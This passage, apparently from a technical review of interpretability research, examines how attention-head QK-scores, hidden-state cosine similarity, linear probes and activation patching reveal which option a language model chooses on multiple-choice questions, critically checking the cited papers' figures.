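Multiplying out the brackets gives four products. The two that contain the average key are the same for every letter in a prompt, so they can't favour one letter over another. The product of the average query and the centred key $k_\delta$ could favour the correct letter if the average query contained a general test for being the correct option. But only the product of the centred query and the centred key carried much information about the correct letter. The researchers suggest that the average parts may instead serve to separate letters from all other tokens.

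Three dimensions captured roughly 65–80% of the variance in the centred queries and keys, and the heads worked just as well when the researchers discarded the rest. In these three dimensions, the keys for A, B, C and D formed tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron. The queries pointed towards the cluster of the correct letter but were much more spread out. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that this spread represents the model's uncertainty about the answer, while the keys stay the same whichever answer is correct.

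To test whether the clusters stand for places in a list (first item, second item and so on) or for the specific letters A to D, the researchers changed the prompts. New separators between the options made no real difference. When random capital letters replaced A to D, the three-dimensional queries and keys recovered only a third to a half of the performance loss they were meant to explain. When numbers replaced the letters, the model did badly and the Correct Letter heads hardly seemed to contribute. The clusters therefore seem to represent both a place in a list and the particular letters.

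The experiments don't establish that "Correct Letter heads" track the correct letter. On topics that a model does well on, it usually chooses the correct letter, so these heads could equally be tracking its choice. In persuasion experiments by Sun, Kong and colleagues, the attention of similar heads moved to the wrong option along with the answer, which supports the second explanation.

### The QK-score

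Tulchinskii and colleagues developed a method for extracting an answer from heads of this type. They call them select-and-copy heads, because such a head selects an option by matching its query to the keys and then copies information about that option. The QK-score of option *i* in one head is

$$S_{QK}^{(l,h)}(i)=q_N^{(l,h)}\cdot k_{t_i}^{(l,h)}$$

where *N* is the last token of the prompt and $t_i$ is the line break after the option. The option with the highest score is the head's answer. No softmax follows, so a sink cannot take anything away from the options. The researchers also take the query and key before RoPE rotates them, so the distance between the two tokens has no direct effect.

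The model itself does not use the resulting score, and the option with the highest QK-score may not be the one that receives the most attention. Position can still influence the score indirectly, because the query and key are computed from hidden states produced by earlier layers with RoPE. The researchers did find that some of the best heads favoured certain letters, and that these preferences partly matched those in the model's output.

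Tulchinskii and colleagues' accuracy figures show only a modest benefit from removing RoPE, although they describe the step as critical. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best head by ordinary attention weight reached 62.7% on MMLU, and the best head by QK-score reached 63.4%. The largest difference on their four question sets was on HellaSwag, where the figures were 59.5% and 63.4%. In Llama 2 7B, ordinary attention did better on two of the four sets.

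The researchers used 5% of the labelled questions, or 500 per set, to select a head and tested it on the other 9,500. Selecting on that many questions limits the effect of luck. If 1,024 heads guessed at random among four options, the luckiest would get about 31% of 500 questions right, compared with about 45% of 50 questions. The researchers also added two options that were never correct, "None of the above" and "I don't know". A head that always favours the last option scores 25% when correct answers are spread evenly across four options, but close to zero when these two are added to the end of the list.

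Since accuracy can hide a preference for a position, they also shuffled the option texts and repeated the experiment. Permutation accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly both times:

$$PA=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}I_j\,I_j^{p}$$

Here $I_j$ is 1 if the answer to question *j* is right in the original order and 0 otherwise, and $I_j^p$ is the same for the shuffled order. A method that always answers A would be right on 25% of questions but have a permutation accuracy of about 6%. On HellaSwag, the output of Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 38.8% and a permutation accuracy of 22.2%, compared with 63.4% and 53.6% for the QK-score. The researchers selected a head separately for each order, so the two runs may use different heads, and permutation accuracy doesn't strictly test whether one head is stable.

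### How much the QK-score gains

The experiments covered 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, from families including Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and DeepSeek. Tulchinskii and colleagues report that a single head beat the model's own zero-shot answers (given without worked examples) by up to 27.4 points on HellaSwag and up to 49.8 points on HaluDialogue, where the task is to choose a suitable reply in a conversation.

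Each "up to" figure comes from one model. The gain of 27.4 points is for Llama 3 8B, whose own accuracy on HellaSwag was 33.5%. The gain of 49.8 points is for Llama 3.1 70B, whose own accuracy on HaluDialogue was 18.9%, worse than guessing among the four real options. This model got 72.9% on MMLU, so it probably had trouble with the format of HaluDialogue. The head's gain there is large mainly because the model's own score was so low.

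Typical gains are much smaller. The table summarises Tulchinskii and colleagues' zero-shot results for eight models: the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and 3.1, each with and without instruction tuning. CosmosQA is a set of reading-comprehension questions.

| Question set | Median gain (points) | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.8 | −0.8 | 5.6 |
| CosmosQA | 3.6 | 2.4 | 15.7 |
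| HellaSwag | 8.6 | −0.5 | 27.4 |
| HaluDialogue | 8.5 | 2.6 | 49.8 |

Over all 32 combinations of model and question set, the head's median gain over the output is about 4.5 points, and in four combinations the head did worse. Every gain above 16 points came from a model without instruction tuning. A clearer prompt also reduced the gain. When the researchers added explicit instructions for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was only 0.2 points on HellaSwag but still 12.6 points on HaluDialogue.

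The comparison is also uneven, because the QK-score uses 500 labelled questions and the model's zero-shot answers use none. PriDe, the correction for letter preferences, needs no labels either. With Llama 3.1 8B, PriDe nearly matched the QK-score on HellaSwag, at 63.0%, and slightly beat it on CosmosQA and HaluDialogue. Much of this model's apparent hidden knowledge could therefore be recovered from its logits. With Llama 2 7B, however, PriDe lowered zero-shot accuracy on all four datasets while the QK-score raised it, so letter preferences cannot explain every gain.

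Worked examples in the prompt have a similar effect. With five examples, the output of Llama 3.1 8B became more accurate than the QK-score on MMLU and CosmosQA and came within 1.3 points of it on HellaSwag. The QK-score kept a clear lead only on HaluDialogue, where it was 5.7 points ahead. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each question set, its zero-shot answers also became more accurate than the QK-score on three of the four sets.

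Tulchinskii and colleagues also tried selecting heads without using labels from the question set. They ranked heads on an artificial task in which the correct option repeats a given word, then averaged the scores of the best 5%. In Llama 3.1 8B, these heads kept more than half of the zero-shot gain on MMLU and CosmosQA, but the gain fell from 24.6 to 10.3 points on HellaSwag and almost disappeared on HaluDialogue. The heads that are best at matching a repeated word are evidently not the best at choosing a continuation or a reply.

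Selecting heads by the answer key finds the head that agrees best with the correct answers, which may not be the head that agrees best with the model's output. A head that always agreed with the output could never be more accurate than the output. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the two was right and the other wrong on about 14% of MMLU questions when the selected head was compared with the output. To predict what a model will answer, a researcher would do better to select heads by their agreement with its output, which requires no answer key.

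### Finding heads without labels

Tulchinskii and colleagues propose a formula, HeadScore, that ranks heads using only their attention:

$$\mathrm{HeadScore}=\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{questions}}\sum_i a_{N,t_i}\Big)\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{questions}}\mathbb{1}\{\arg\max_i a_{N,t_i}\neq\hat\imath\}\Big)$$

The first factor is the head's average attention on the line breaks after the options. The second is the share of questions on which the head's most-attended option is not *î*, the option it most often attends to most. If a head puts an average of 0.6 of its attention on the line breaks and attends most to *î* on 40% of questions, its HeadScore is 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.36. A head that always attends most to the last option scores zero, however strong its attention, so the second factor guards against the weakness in selecting copy heads by attention margin.

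In Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, the head with the highest HeadScore on unlabelled questions was among the most consistently accurate. But Tulchinskii and colleagues note that other heads with high scores performed badly. This can happen because a head that attends strongly to a random option on each question also scores well. HeadScore can therefore produce a short list of heads, but they must be compared with the model's output or the answer key to find which ones track the model's choice or the correct answer.

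The same heads are often reliable across tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the reliable heads are in layers 12 to 21 of 32, and four of them are more accurate than the model's zero-shot output on all four question sets. On the artificial task, the 20 best heads were at least 98.5% accurate in English, Italian, French and Russian. Heads in the older Llama 2 7B were less robust, and its four best heads on real questions became less accurate when the researchers replaced the option letters with other symbols.

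### Removing the heads

A head may predict answers accurately even if the model doesn't need it. Tulchinskii and colleagues tested whether models need such heads by zero-ablation, which replaces the output of chosen heads with zeros. They removed all the select-and-copy heads whose QK-scores were better than chance and, for comparison, five random sets of the same number of heads. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, removing the select-and-copy heads reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions to nearly the level of guessing.

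The results were less clear for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Accuracy again fell substantially, but removing random heads sometimes lowered it about as much. The researchers suggest that other heads contribute to the decision in tuned models. Even in the base model, the experiment removed many heads at once, so it supports a causal role for the group but not for the single head with the best QK-score. Researchers also disagree about whether attention explains a model's answer more generally.

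### After written reasoning

In the experiments described so far, the model had to answer immediately. In *Think, Align, Select*, Obozov, Tulchinskii and colleagues applied the QK-score to models that first reason in writing. The keys still come from the line breaks after the options, but the query comes from the token just before the final answer letter, so it can reflect the reasoning. They tested eight models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

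Without reasoning, the QK-score was more accurate than the output in all eight models, by 4.6 to 32.7 points. But the outputs were weak, with Qwen3-32B answering only 23.2% of the questions correctly, so part of the gain may again come from the models' trouble with the format. With reasoning, the outputs improved in every model, and the QK-score remained more accurate in only three.

Reasoning didn't consistently make the QK-score more accurate in *Think, Align, Select*, which doesn't support the abstract's claim that reasoning "systematically strengthens" the alignment of queries and keys. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy rose with reasoning in three of the eight models, most in Llama 3.1 8B, from 33.4% to 44.6%. In Qwen3-32B it fell from 44.4% to 37.2%. On a multiple-choice variant of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, it rose in only two models. The QK-score seems most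 useful when the model hasn't had a chance to reason, and it then also takes much less computation than generating up to 3,000 tokens.

Obozov and colleagues also used the score to choose among complete solutions to open-ended problems. They had Llama 3.1 8B write eight solutions to each problem and kept the problems that had both right and wrong solutions. For each solution, they computed the QK-score between its last token and the line break at the end of the problem. On 259 mathematics problems, the solution with the highest score was correct 53.8% of the time, compared with 32.0% for a baseline that used agreement among the solutions. When they selected the head on questions from Humanity's Last Exam instead, the figure dropped to 40.2%. On Humanity's Last Exam itself, the best result was only 1.5 points above the baseline, so a head that works for one kind of problem may help little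 with another.

### One head or all of them

Averaging attention over every head and layer avoids having to choose a head, but it dilutes the signal. If four of 1,024 heads put 0.5 more attention on one option than on another, and the remaining heads treat the two alike, the average difference is only 0.002. Attention sinks and position preferences can easily produce larger differences.

Klein and Nabi found that RoBERTa resolved 70.3% of the pronouns in one test set correctly, yet its average attention to the right noun and to the wrong noun differed by only 0.009 overall and 0.020 in the last three layers. After they trained the model to concentrate its attention on one candidate, the differences grew to 0.061 overall and 0.306 in the last three layers. The small difference in the original model was therefore compatible with a fairly good ability to choose.

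Different layers can also favour different options on the same question. Tulchinskii and colleagues counted how many of the 28 heads in each layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave each option the highest QK-score. In the first layer, all 28 favoured option A. The researchers interpret this as a preference for the first position, but the options may simply be tied. No attention has taken place yet, so the hidden state is the same at every line break, and without RoPE the scores should be equal.

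Slightly before the middle of the network, up to 25 of the 28 heads in a layer selected "I don't know", whether or not the model answered correctly. Tulchinskii and colleagues call this an uncertainty sink, which is unrelated to the attention sink at the first token. "I don't know" was also the last option in the list, so the heads may have favoured its position. On a question the model answered correctly, the correct option became the most common selection about two thirds of the way through the network, and later as many as 22 of the 28 heads selected it. The heads agreed less on a question the model got wrong. An average over all layers would mix the late agreement with the earlier selections of A and "I don't know".

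Relying on a single head is risky because even good heads can disagree. Tulchinskii and colleagues give an example with three heads and a question about which singer appeared in the film *A League of Their Own*. Two heads gave the highest QK-score to Madonna, the correct answer, and the third gave it to Whitney Houston. Averaging over a small group of selected heads can reduce such errors. In Llama 3.1 8B with five worked examples, the group chosen on the artificial task reached 63.5% on MMLU, compared with 62.0% for the best single head. On HaluDialogue, however, the single head selected on labelled questions reached 67.0% and the group 62.9%, so the benefit of averaging depends on whether the selected heads suit the task.

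## Can similarity between hidden states show the choice?

Similarity between whole hidden states is a poor guide to which candidate a model is choosing. States from the same layer tend to resemble each other whatever the text is about, and much of the difference between them is unrelated to the answer. Methods that learn which part of a hidden state to compare work better.

The usual measure is cosine similarity, which divides the dot product of two vectors by their lengths:

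$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Length makes no difference, so (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a cosine similarity of 1.

In the Australia example, a researcher could compare the hidden state at the final colon with the state at the end of each option, and take the option with the highest cosine similarity as the model's choice. The state at the final colon is better for this comparison than the state at the end of the question, because only the former can include information from all four options.

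Another method appends "Canberra" to the question in one run and "Sydney" in another, then compares the two final states. This comparison requires knowing the correct answer and produces one number for the pair. The number measures how differently the model represents the right and wrong answers, but not which it would choose. Researchers also compare hidden states from repeated runs on the same question to check whether the runs have converged.

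### Why unrelated states look alike

The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have opposite second numbers, but their dot product is 99 and each has a length of √101, so their cosine similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98. The cosine is this high because the large first number, which they share, contributes far more to it than the second.

Real hidden states have the same problem, which researchers call anisotropy. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) models each state as a vector μ that all states in the layer share, plus a deviation. If the deviations of two states are unrelated and are typically *r* times as long as μ, the cosine of the two states is about

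$$\frac{1}{1+r^2}$$

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measured this ratio for the average hidden state of each token type. In GPT-2 it was around 0.8 in the early and middle layers, which would give unrelated tokens a cosine of about 0.61, and 0.3 in the last layer, which would give about 0.92. In the deeper layers of Gemma-2 it was 0.6 to 0.7, which would give about 0.7. A cosine of 0.9 between the final state and an option may therefore be normal.

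The baseline also depends on where in the model the vectors come from. In Llama models, *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that the average cosine between randomly chosen words rises sharply in the second layer and then falls. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compared ten sentences on unrelated topics in Mamba, a language model that keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention. The average cosine between sentences was 0.9999 for the final summaries and 0.453 for averages of the token outputs.

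### What centring can and cannot fix

The centred cosine is the cosine between states after the mean vector is subtracted from each. The mean of (10, 1) and (10, −1) is (10, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1.

That −1 is partly an artefact, because any two different vectors point in opposite directions once they are centred on their own mean. The effect is weaker with more vectors. The *n* centred vectors add up to zero, so if they are equally long, their average pairwise cosine must be −1/(*n* − 1), which is −1/3 for four options, whatever their content. Researchers therefore need to estimate the mean from many other prompts, not only from the candidates they want to compare.

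The idea predates current language models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports that in 2018 Mu and Viswanath proposed subtracting the mean from word vectors and removing a few of the strongest remaining directions, which reflected word frequency more than meaning.

Centring doesn't always help. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) examined how well distances between a model's hidden states for demographic groups matched survey data. Centring raised the correlation over all pairs from 0.185 to 0.301. But it lowered the correlation within each of the three group types on which it was tried, and the study needed to compare groups of the same type. Centring may therefore improve results over a whole dataset by separating topics, without making the candidate answers to a question easier to distinguish.

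Centring with a single mean also doesn't remove the effect of length. Researchers often represent an option by the average of its tokens' hidden states. Averaging over *n* tokens keeps the shared vector μ but shrinks independent deviations by a factor of √*n*, so the averages for longer texts lie closer to μ and to each other. Suppose that a typical token's deviation has half the squared length of μ, and that the question is long enough for its average to be almost equal to μ. A one-token option would then have a cosine of about 0.82 with the question, and a five-token option about 0.95, even if neither was related to it. Real tokens in a sentence are not independent, so the effect may be smaller, but comparing options at a single token each avoids averaging.

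### A decision state that resembled the wrong answer

Ding, Jin and Ji (2026), in *Bongard*, tested whether the hidden state at the point of decision resembles the answer a model gives. Their model, also called Bongard, is not a chat model. One half of the network reads a description of a situation, and the other half reads a question about it with the candidate answers. Instead of writing text, the model scores each candidate with a small trained component, or head, that combines the hidden state *h* after that candidate with the decision state *g* at the end of the question:

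$$z_i=w\cdot h_i+\frac{(W_c h_i)\cdot(W_g g)}{\sqrt{256}}$$

The researchers paired each multiple-choice question with two yes-or-no questions about the same evidence. One asked whether the correct option was the answer, and the other whether a wrong option was. If the decision state represented the answer, it should resemble the state for the correct option's "yes" more than the state for the wrong option's "no".

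Raw cosine barely distinguished related questions from unrelated ones, with one minus the cosine at 0.0051 for true pairs and 0.0071 for unrelated pairs. Centring made the difference clear, with average cosines of 0.46 for true pairs and −0.01 for unrelated ones. But the decision state was even closer to the wrong option's "no", at 0.54, although the model answered these multiple-choice questions with 99.6% accuracy. On held-out questions, the correct option's state was the nearer of the two in only 23% of cases, so picking the nearer one would have done worse than chance.

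The scoring formula helps explain how this is possible. The head reduces *g* from 2,560 dimensions to 256, and those 256 contain only 11.9% of the variation in *g* between questions, about as much as a random selection of 256 would. Cosine similarity counts the other 88% as well. The states after the candidates also contribute directly to the score.

A head and cosine similarity can rank the same options differently. Suppose the decision state is (5, 1) and the states of two options are (5, 0) and (1, 1). Their cosines with the decision state are 0.98 and 0.83, so the first option is more similar. A head that multiplies only the second numbers gives the options scores of 0 and 1, which ranks the second option higher.

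Ding and colleagues then trained the model further, partly with an objective that pulled the decision state towards the correct option's "yes" and away from the wrong option's "no". After this training, the decision state was closer to the correct option's state in 77% of cases, and the raw cosine between unrelated decision states fell from 0.993 to 0.48. Training can make similarity reflect the answer, but the model already answered these questions almost perfectly before it was trained further.

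### Learned projections and linear probes

In *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*, Rastogi (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B to choose by cosine similarity. Two learned matrices projected the hidden states at the end of the question and of each option into 256 dimensions. Each option's score was the scaled cosine between its projection and the question's. Training also adjusted the language model through small added matrices.

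On the 15 sources used in training, this method reached an average accuracy of 82.0% on held-out questions, compared with 81.9% for a head with 52 times as many parameters and 81.6% for the letter logits of a model trained the same way. On five new sources, the letter logits were 1.4 points ahead. That lead came entirely from a reading-comprehension test with options labelled A to D. Each method had only one training run, so small differences are weak evidence, but cosine similarity can clearly work well for choosing an answer once training has determined what to compare. The QK-score is similar, but it uses an attention head's query and key matrices, which already exist in the model.

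A linear probe learns a weight for each dimension of a hidden state instead of comparing two states. For the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), a probe with weights (0, 1) and no constant multiplies the shared 10 by zero and outputs probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. Cosine similarity has no learned weights, so dimensions with large values dominate it even if they are unrelated to the answer.

A probe has to be trained on labels, and those labels determine whether it detects the model's choice or correctness. Cosine similarity can be computed without labels, but it depends on topic, wording and position as well as on the answer.

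*Hidden Commitment* gave a small Qwen model two documents that supported incompatible answers. The sign of the hidden state's component along one direction indicated which document the model used for its answer, and changing that component changed which document it used. The sign does not indicate whether the chosen document is right.

Other geometric measures are calculated across a set of questions, so they can't identify the choice on any one of them. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* estimated intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which a set of hidden states varies, in 28 models answering multiple-choice questions. The dimension was low in early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. The paper interprets the final fall as convergence on information relevant to the decision.

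### Right answers compared with distractors

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, appended either the correct answer or a distractor to each question and compared the final hidden states, $h^+$ and $h^-$. To allow for anisotropy, they subtracted the average cosine between random pairs from the same question set:

$$\mathrm{sim}_{adj}=\cos(h^+,h^-)-\mathbb{E}_{i,j}[\cos(h_i,h_j)]$$

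Centring subtracts a vector before the comparison, while this adjustment subtracts a number after it. If random pairs had an average cosine of 0.99, the adjusted similarity of (10, 1) and (10, −1) would be −0.01, while their centred cosine is −1. The adjustment shows whether a pair is more alike than usual, but it doesn't magnify the small differences that the shared direction hides.

The researchers tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B on two sets of mostly factual questions (SciQ and BioMixQA) and two sets that require more reasoning (LogiQA and MathQA). The hidden states for right and wrong answers were generally more similar on the reasoning questions. The researchers point out that this could reflect how people write the wrong answers. Wrong answers to factual questions often name a different thing, while wrong answers to reasoning questions often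 have almost the same wording as the right one. "The train takes 17 minutes" and "The train takes 18 minutes" would have similar hidden states even if the model strongly favored one of them.

They also trained linear probes to identify the correct option from the hidden state just before the model answers. The table shows the probe accuracy at the best layer of Qwen2.5-7B, minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common correct letter.

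| Question set | Gain over guessing (points) |
|---|---|
| SciQ | 69 |
| BioMixQA | 22 |
| LogiQA | 18 |
| MathQA | 11 |

In the other two models, the probes stayed close to this baseline on LogiQA and MathQA. The two kinds of question had used different prompt templates, so the researchers tested every question set with both. The probes still did better on the factual questions under either template. Wang and colleagues caution that a probe's poor performance doesn't prove the information is missing. The model may also start writing before it has worked out the answer to a problem that takes several steps.

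The entropy of Qwen2.5-7B's attention fluctuated more during wrong answers than during right ones on SciQ, MathQA and LogiQA, but its average level hardly differed. The researchers calculated this entropy from attention weights averaged over all heads in a layer, and it is high when attention is spread over many tokens. They examined a lower, a middle and an upper layer, and the difference in fluctuation was significant in every case except the middle layer on SciQ. Since this entropy covers the whole text, it can't show which candidate the model favours. The researchers also did no causal tests, so the fluctuations may be a by-product of difficult questions.

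In one check, they measured the share of near-zero values in the hidden state at the last token and ranked 24 question sets by that share in the earliest layers. When they added "Answer:" to the end of every prompt, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.37 with the old one. Much of the apparent difference between tasks depended on how the prompts ended, which is a reason to be careful when comparing final states.

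### From the winning option to its letter

Probes can track a choice through the prompt more closely than similarity can. Wong and colleagues, whose probes identified the winning option's content before its letter, first analyzed the hidden states without labels. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The states at the option letters clustered by position in the list, and within these clusters they separated by whether the preceding option was correct. For instance, the state at the letter C differed depending on whether B was the right answer.

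The researchers then trained a probe to recognise the correct option from the hidden state at the line break after it. Its performance on ARC-Easy improved with depth and remained strong in late layers. They applied the same probe, without retraining, to a simpler task with four colours as options and prompts such as "This object is white. What color is this object?" It picked the correct colour every time in layers 12–27 of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and layers 20–35 of Qwen3-8B. This suggests that the probe had learned something about correct options in general, not just science questions. But copying a colour is so easy that we can learn little about errors from this test.

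The probes for the winner among all four options were most accurate in the middle layers at the last line break, and their accuracy at that position fell in later layers. When the researchers shuffled the letters and scored these probes on the new letter, the probes failed at that position in every layer. The researchers suggest that the model later moves the decision to the answer position, where it connects the winning text to its letter.

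To test whether the model uses this information, they turned to activation patching. They ran the model on an original prompt and on a changed one in which two options had swapped letters or texts, so that a different letter was correct. They then copied parts of the hidden states from the original run into the changed run and measured how far the logit ℓ of the original letter recovered:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}}-\ell_{\text{changed}}}{\ell_{\text{original}}-\ell_{\text{changed}}}$$

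At the line breaks after the options, they copied either the whole hidden state or only its component along the probe's direction. They tried two places for the copy, the option with the same text and the option with the same letter. In the results, a value of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it restored the logit completely.

| Copied component | Destination | Llama, letters swapped | Llama, texts swapped | Qwen, letters swapped | Qwen, texts swapped |
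|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe direction | Same text | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Probe direction | Same letter | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Whole state | Same text | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Whole state | Same letter | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

Copying a single direction between options with the same letter restored up to 87% of the logit, so the model evidently uses something along that direction. Wong and colleagues conclude that this component is tied to the letter. A simpler possibility is that the direction means "this option is correct". When they matched options by text, they copied the correct option's value into an option that was already correct, so there was little to change. When they matched by letter, they gave a wrong option the value of a correct one, and the model moved towards that option's letter. This explanation would account for the values near zero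 in the first row, but not for the −0.28.

The whole-state results suggest that the hidden state at the line break also encodes the option's letter. Copying the state of "white" from a prompt where its letter was A into a prompt where its letter was B restored much of the logit for A.

By contrast, patching the part of the hidden state that the four-way probes read had almost no effect at the line break after the last option, although the probes could read the winning text there. The effect grew at the colon after "Answer" and became strong only at the opening bracket just before the letter, where it exceeded 1. So the information the probes read at the end of the options was not enough to control the answer. This may be because later layers can still use information from the line breaks after the individual options, which the patch left unchanged. The experiments used only two fairly small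 models and one prompt format, so the exact positions may differ in other models or formats.

### Why a mark on the correct option is not enough

These findings could suggest that the model marks each option as right or wrong when it reaches the end of that option, and later looks up the letter of the one marked right. Researchers call such a mark a "correct answer feature". This mechanism can't fully explain multiple-choice ability, because a model sometimes has to choose an option that it couldn't have identified as correct while processing that option.

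If a question asks for the largest number and the options are 40, 70, 55 and 20, the hidden state at the line break after 40 can't contain information about whether a larger number follows. Similarly, when a prompt lists Melbourne, Canberra, Sydney and Perth before asking for the capital of Australia, the hidden state at the end of "Canberra" can't mark it as the answer, because the question comes later.

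Some Llama 3 models still answer more than 90% of questions correctly on certain tasks when the options come before the question. The attention heads that make the largest direct contributions to the correct letter's logit are nearly the same in either order. This suggests that the models use much the same method in both cases, and that the method can't depend on marks at the options. However, the same late heads could receive their information from different earlier components, and the evidence covers only one family of models.

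The two sets of findings are compatible if a correctness mark helps when it is available but isn't necessary. Wong and colleagues put the question first in all their prompts, so a mark was possible for most options. When the options come first, the model can still compare the question with each option's content at the final position, as the QK-score does. A probe trained at the ends of the options may therefore work well in one prompt format and fail in another, even if the model answers correctly in both.

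### Agreement between repeated runs

In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) used hidden-state similarity to study when an agent settles on an approach. An agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as a search engine. The researchers ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times, with some randomness, on each of 100 questions from HotpotQA, which asks about facts spread over several articles. They took the hidden state of the last token at the fourth step of each run and averaged the raw cosine over all pairs of runs.

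At layer 40, this similarity had a correlation of −0.35 with how much the number of steps varied between runs, so runs with more similar states tended to be more consistent in length. The correlation was also negative in two other models, at −0.65 for Qwen-2.5-72B and −0.36 for Phi-3-Medium. It reached −0.83 for Llama on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps. But it was −0.02 on the harder half of the HotpotQA questions.

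Similarity between runs didn't show whether the agent was right. The researchers compared 62 questions that Llama nearly always answered correctly with 21 that it nearly always got wrong, mostly by giving the same answer. The average similarity was 0.903 for the correct group and 0.932 for the wrong one, and the difference was not significant. Similarity also didn't predict whether the runs would agree on an answer (the correlation was −0.13). In this experiment, it reflected how consistently the agent worked, not which answer it chose or whether that answer was correct.

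Much of the relationship between hidden-state similarity and consistency arises because runs that find the same documents have similar text in their prompts, which makes their hidden states similar too. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted consistency better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63. After the researchers controlled for text similarity, the hidden states did not significantly improve the prediction.

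They also added text to the prompt at step 3 without changing anything before it. Neutral filler raised the average similarity from 0.922 to 0.979 but didn't make the runs more consistent. An instruction to commit to one strategy raised similarity to 0.995 and reduced the variation in length by 28% compared with the filler, but didn't improve accuracy. Compared with the unmodified agent, the reduction was 15% and no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

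A monitor based on similarity could still help decide which questions need more attempts. Mehta and Datta trained one to separate the most consistent fifth of questions from the least consistent fifth, and it reached an AUROC of 0.97 with ten runs and 0.81 with three. These figures leave out the 60% of questions in between, which are harder to classify. Mehta and Datta recommend checking the answer separately before stopping an agent early because its runs agree.

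## What happens to the signals when the model is wrong?

When a model gives a wrong answer, its attention may be flat (spread almost evenly over the candidates), misdirected (on the wrong part of the prompt) or unchanged (much the same as when it answers correctly). These categories describe attention best, and hidden states and logits have different problems.

The pattern a researcher finds depends partly on the measure. The table gives invented attention masses for the Australia example, where B is correct. The last column is the entropy of the four masses after rescaling them to sum to one.

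| Case | A | B | C | D | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer (B) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1.76 |
| Wrong answer (C), flat attention | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 2.00 |
| Wrong answer (C), misdirected attention | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 1.76 |

Entropy measures how concentrated attention is, regardless of where it goes, so it is the same for the right answer and the misdirected one. A researcher who recorded only entropy would miss that attention had moved from Canberra to Sydney.

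### Flat attention in visual puzzles

The clearest report of flat attention is *Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on image puzzles adapted from human intelligence tests. In one task, the model sees a sheet of paper being folded and punched, and must pick the picture of it unfolded. Across the tasks, people averaged about 80%, and no model averaged more than about 33%. Guessing would give 16–25%, depending on the task.

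For 200 of these puzzles, the researchers measured how much attention each option received while the model wrote out its reasoning. The score of option *k* is

$$\mathrm{OAS}_k=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{p\in R_k}a_t(p)$$

where *T* is the set of reasoning tokens, $R_k$ is the set of image patches that show option *k*, and $a_t(p)$ is the share of token *t*'s attention to the image that falls on patch *p*. If a model wrote only two tokens, with 0.30 and 0.10 of their attention on option B, the score of B would be 0.20. The weights come from the last layer, averaged over its heads.

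| Answers | Number | Options compared | Average scores | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87 | Correct option and distractors | 0.24 and 0.16 | < 0.001 |
| Wrong | 113 | Chosen option and correct option | 0.18 and 0.17 | 0.40 |

When the model answered correctly, the correct option received 50% more attention than the average distractor. When it answered wrongly, the option it chose received almost no more attention than the correct one. Attention to the correct option correlated with getting the puzzle right (r = 0.34).

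The two rows compare different things. According to the appendix, 0.18 and 0.17 are attention to the chosen wrong option and to the correct option, although the main text seems to describe them as attention to the correct option and to the distractors. The model's attention to its own choice was therefore barely higher than its attention to the right answer. The result doesn't show whether both received more attention than the other options.

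Some image patches attract attention regardless of the question, like attention sinks in text. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with relative attention, which is intended to remove this background. The correlation with accuracy rose to 0.41, and the preference for the correct option on right answers became clearer. Wrong answers still showed no significant difference between the chosen option and the correct one (p = 0.31). Background patches are therefore unlikely to explain the lack of a significant difference, but the rerun isn't an independent replication because it used the same answers.

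### How flat the attention really was

When the model was wrong, attention may still have favoured the chosen option slightly, even though the difference was not significant. The reported t value of 0.84 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.01 to 0.03 for the chosen option's advantage, which is much smaller than the 0.08 gap on right answers.

The average also shows little about individual answers. Both scores had a standard deviation of 0.07 on wrong answers. If they varied independently, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of about 0.10, which is larger than the average gap on right answers. Attention may therefore have clearly favoured the chosen option on many wrong answers and the correct option on many others, and these cases would cancel out in the average.

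Several of the published figures also conflict. The main text gives 87 degrees of freedom for the right answers and 112 for the wrong ones, which would mean 201 puzzles. The appendix gives 86 and 112, which fits the stated total of 200, so the 87 looks like a typing error.

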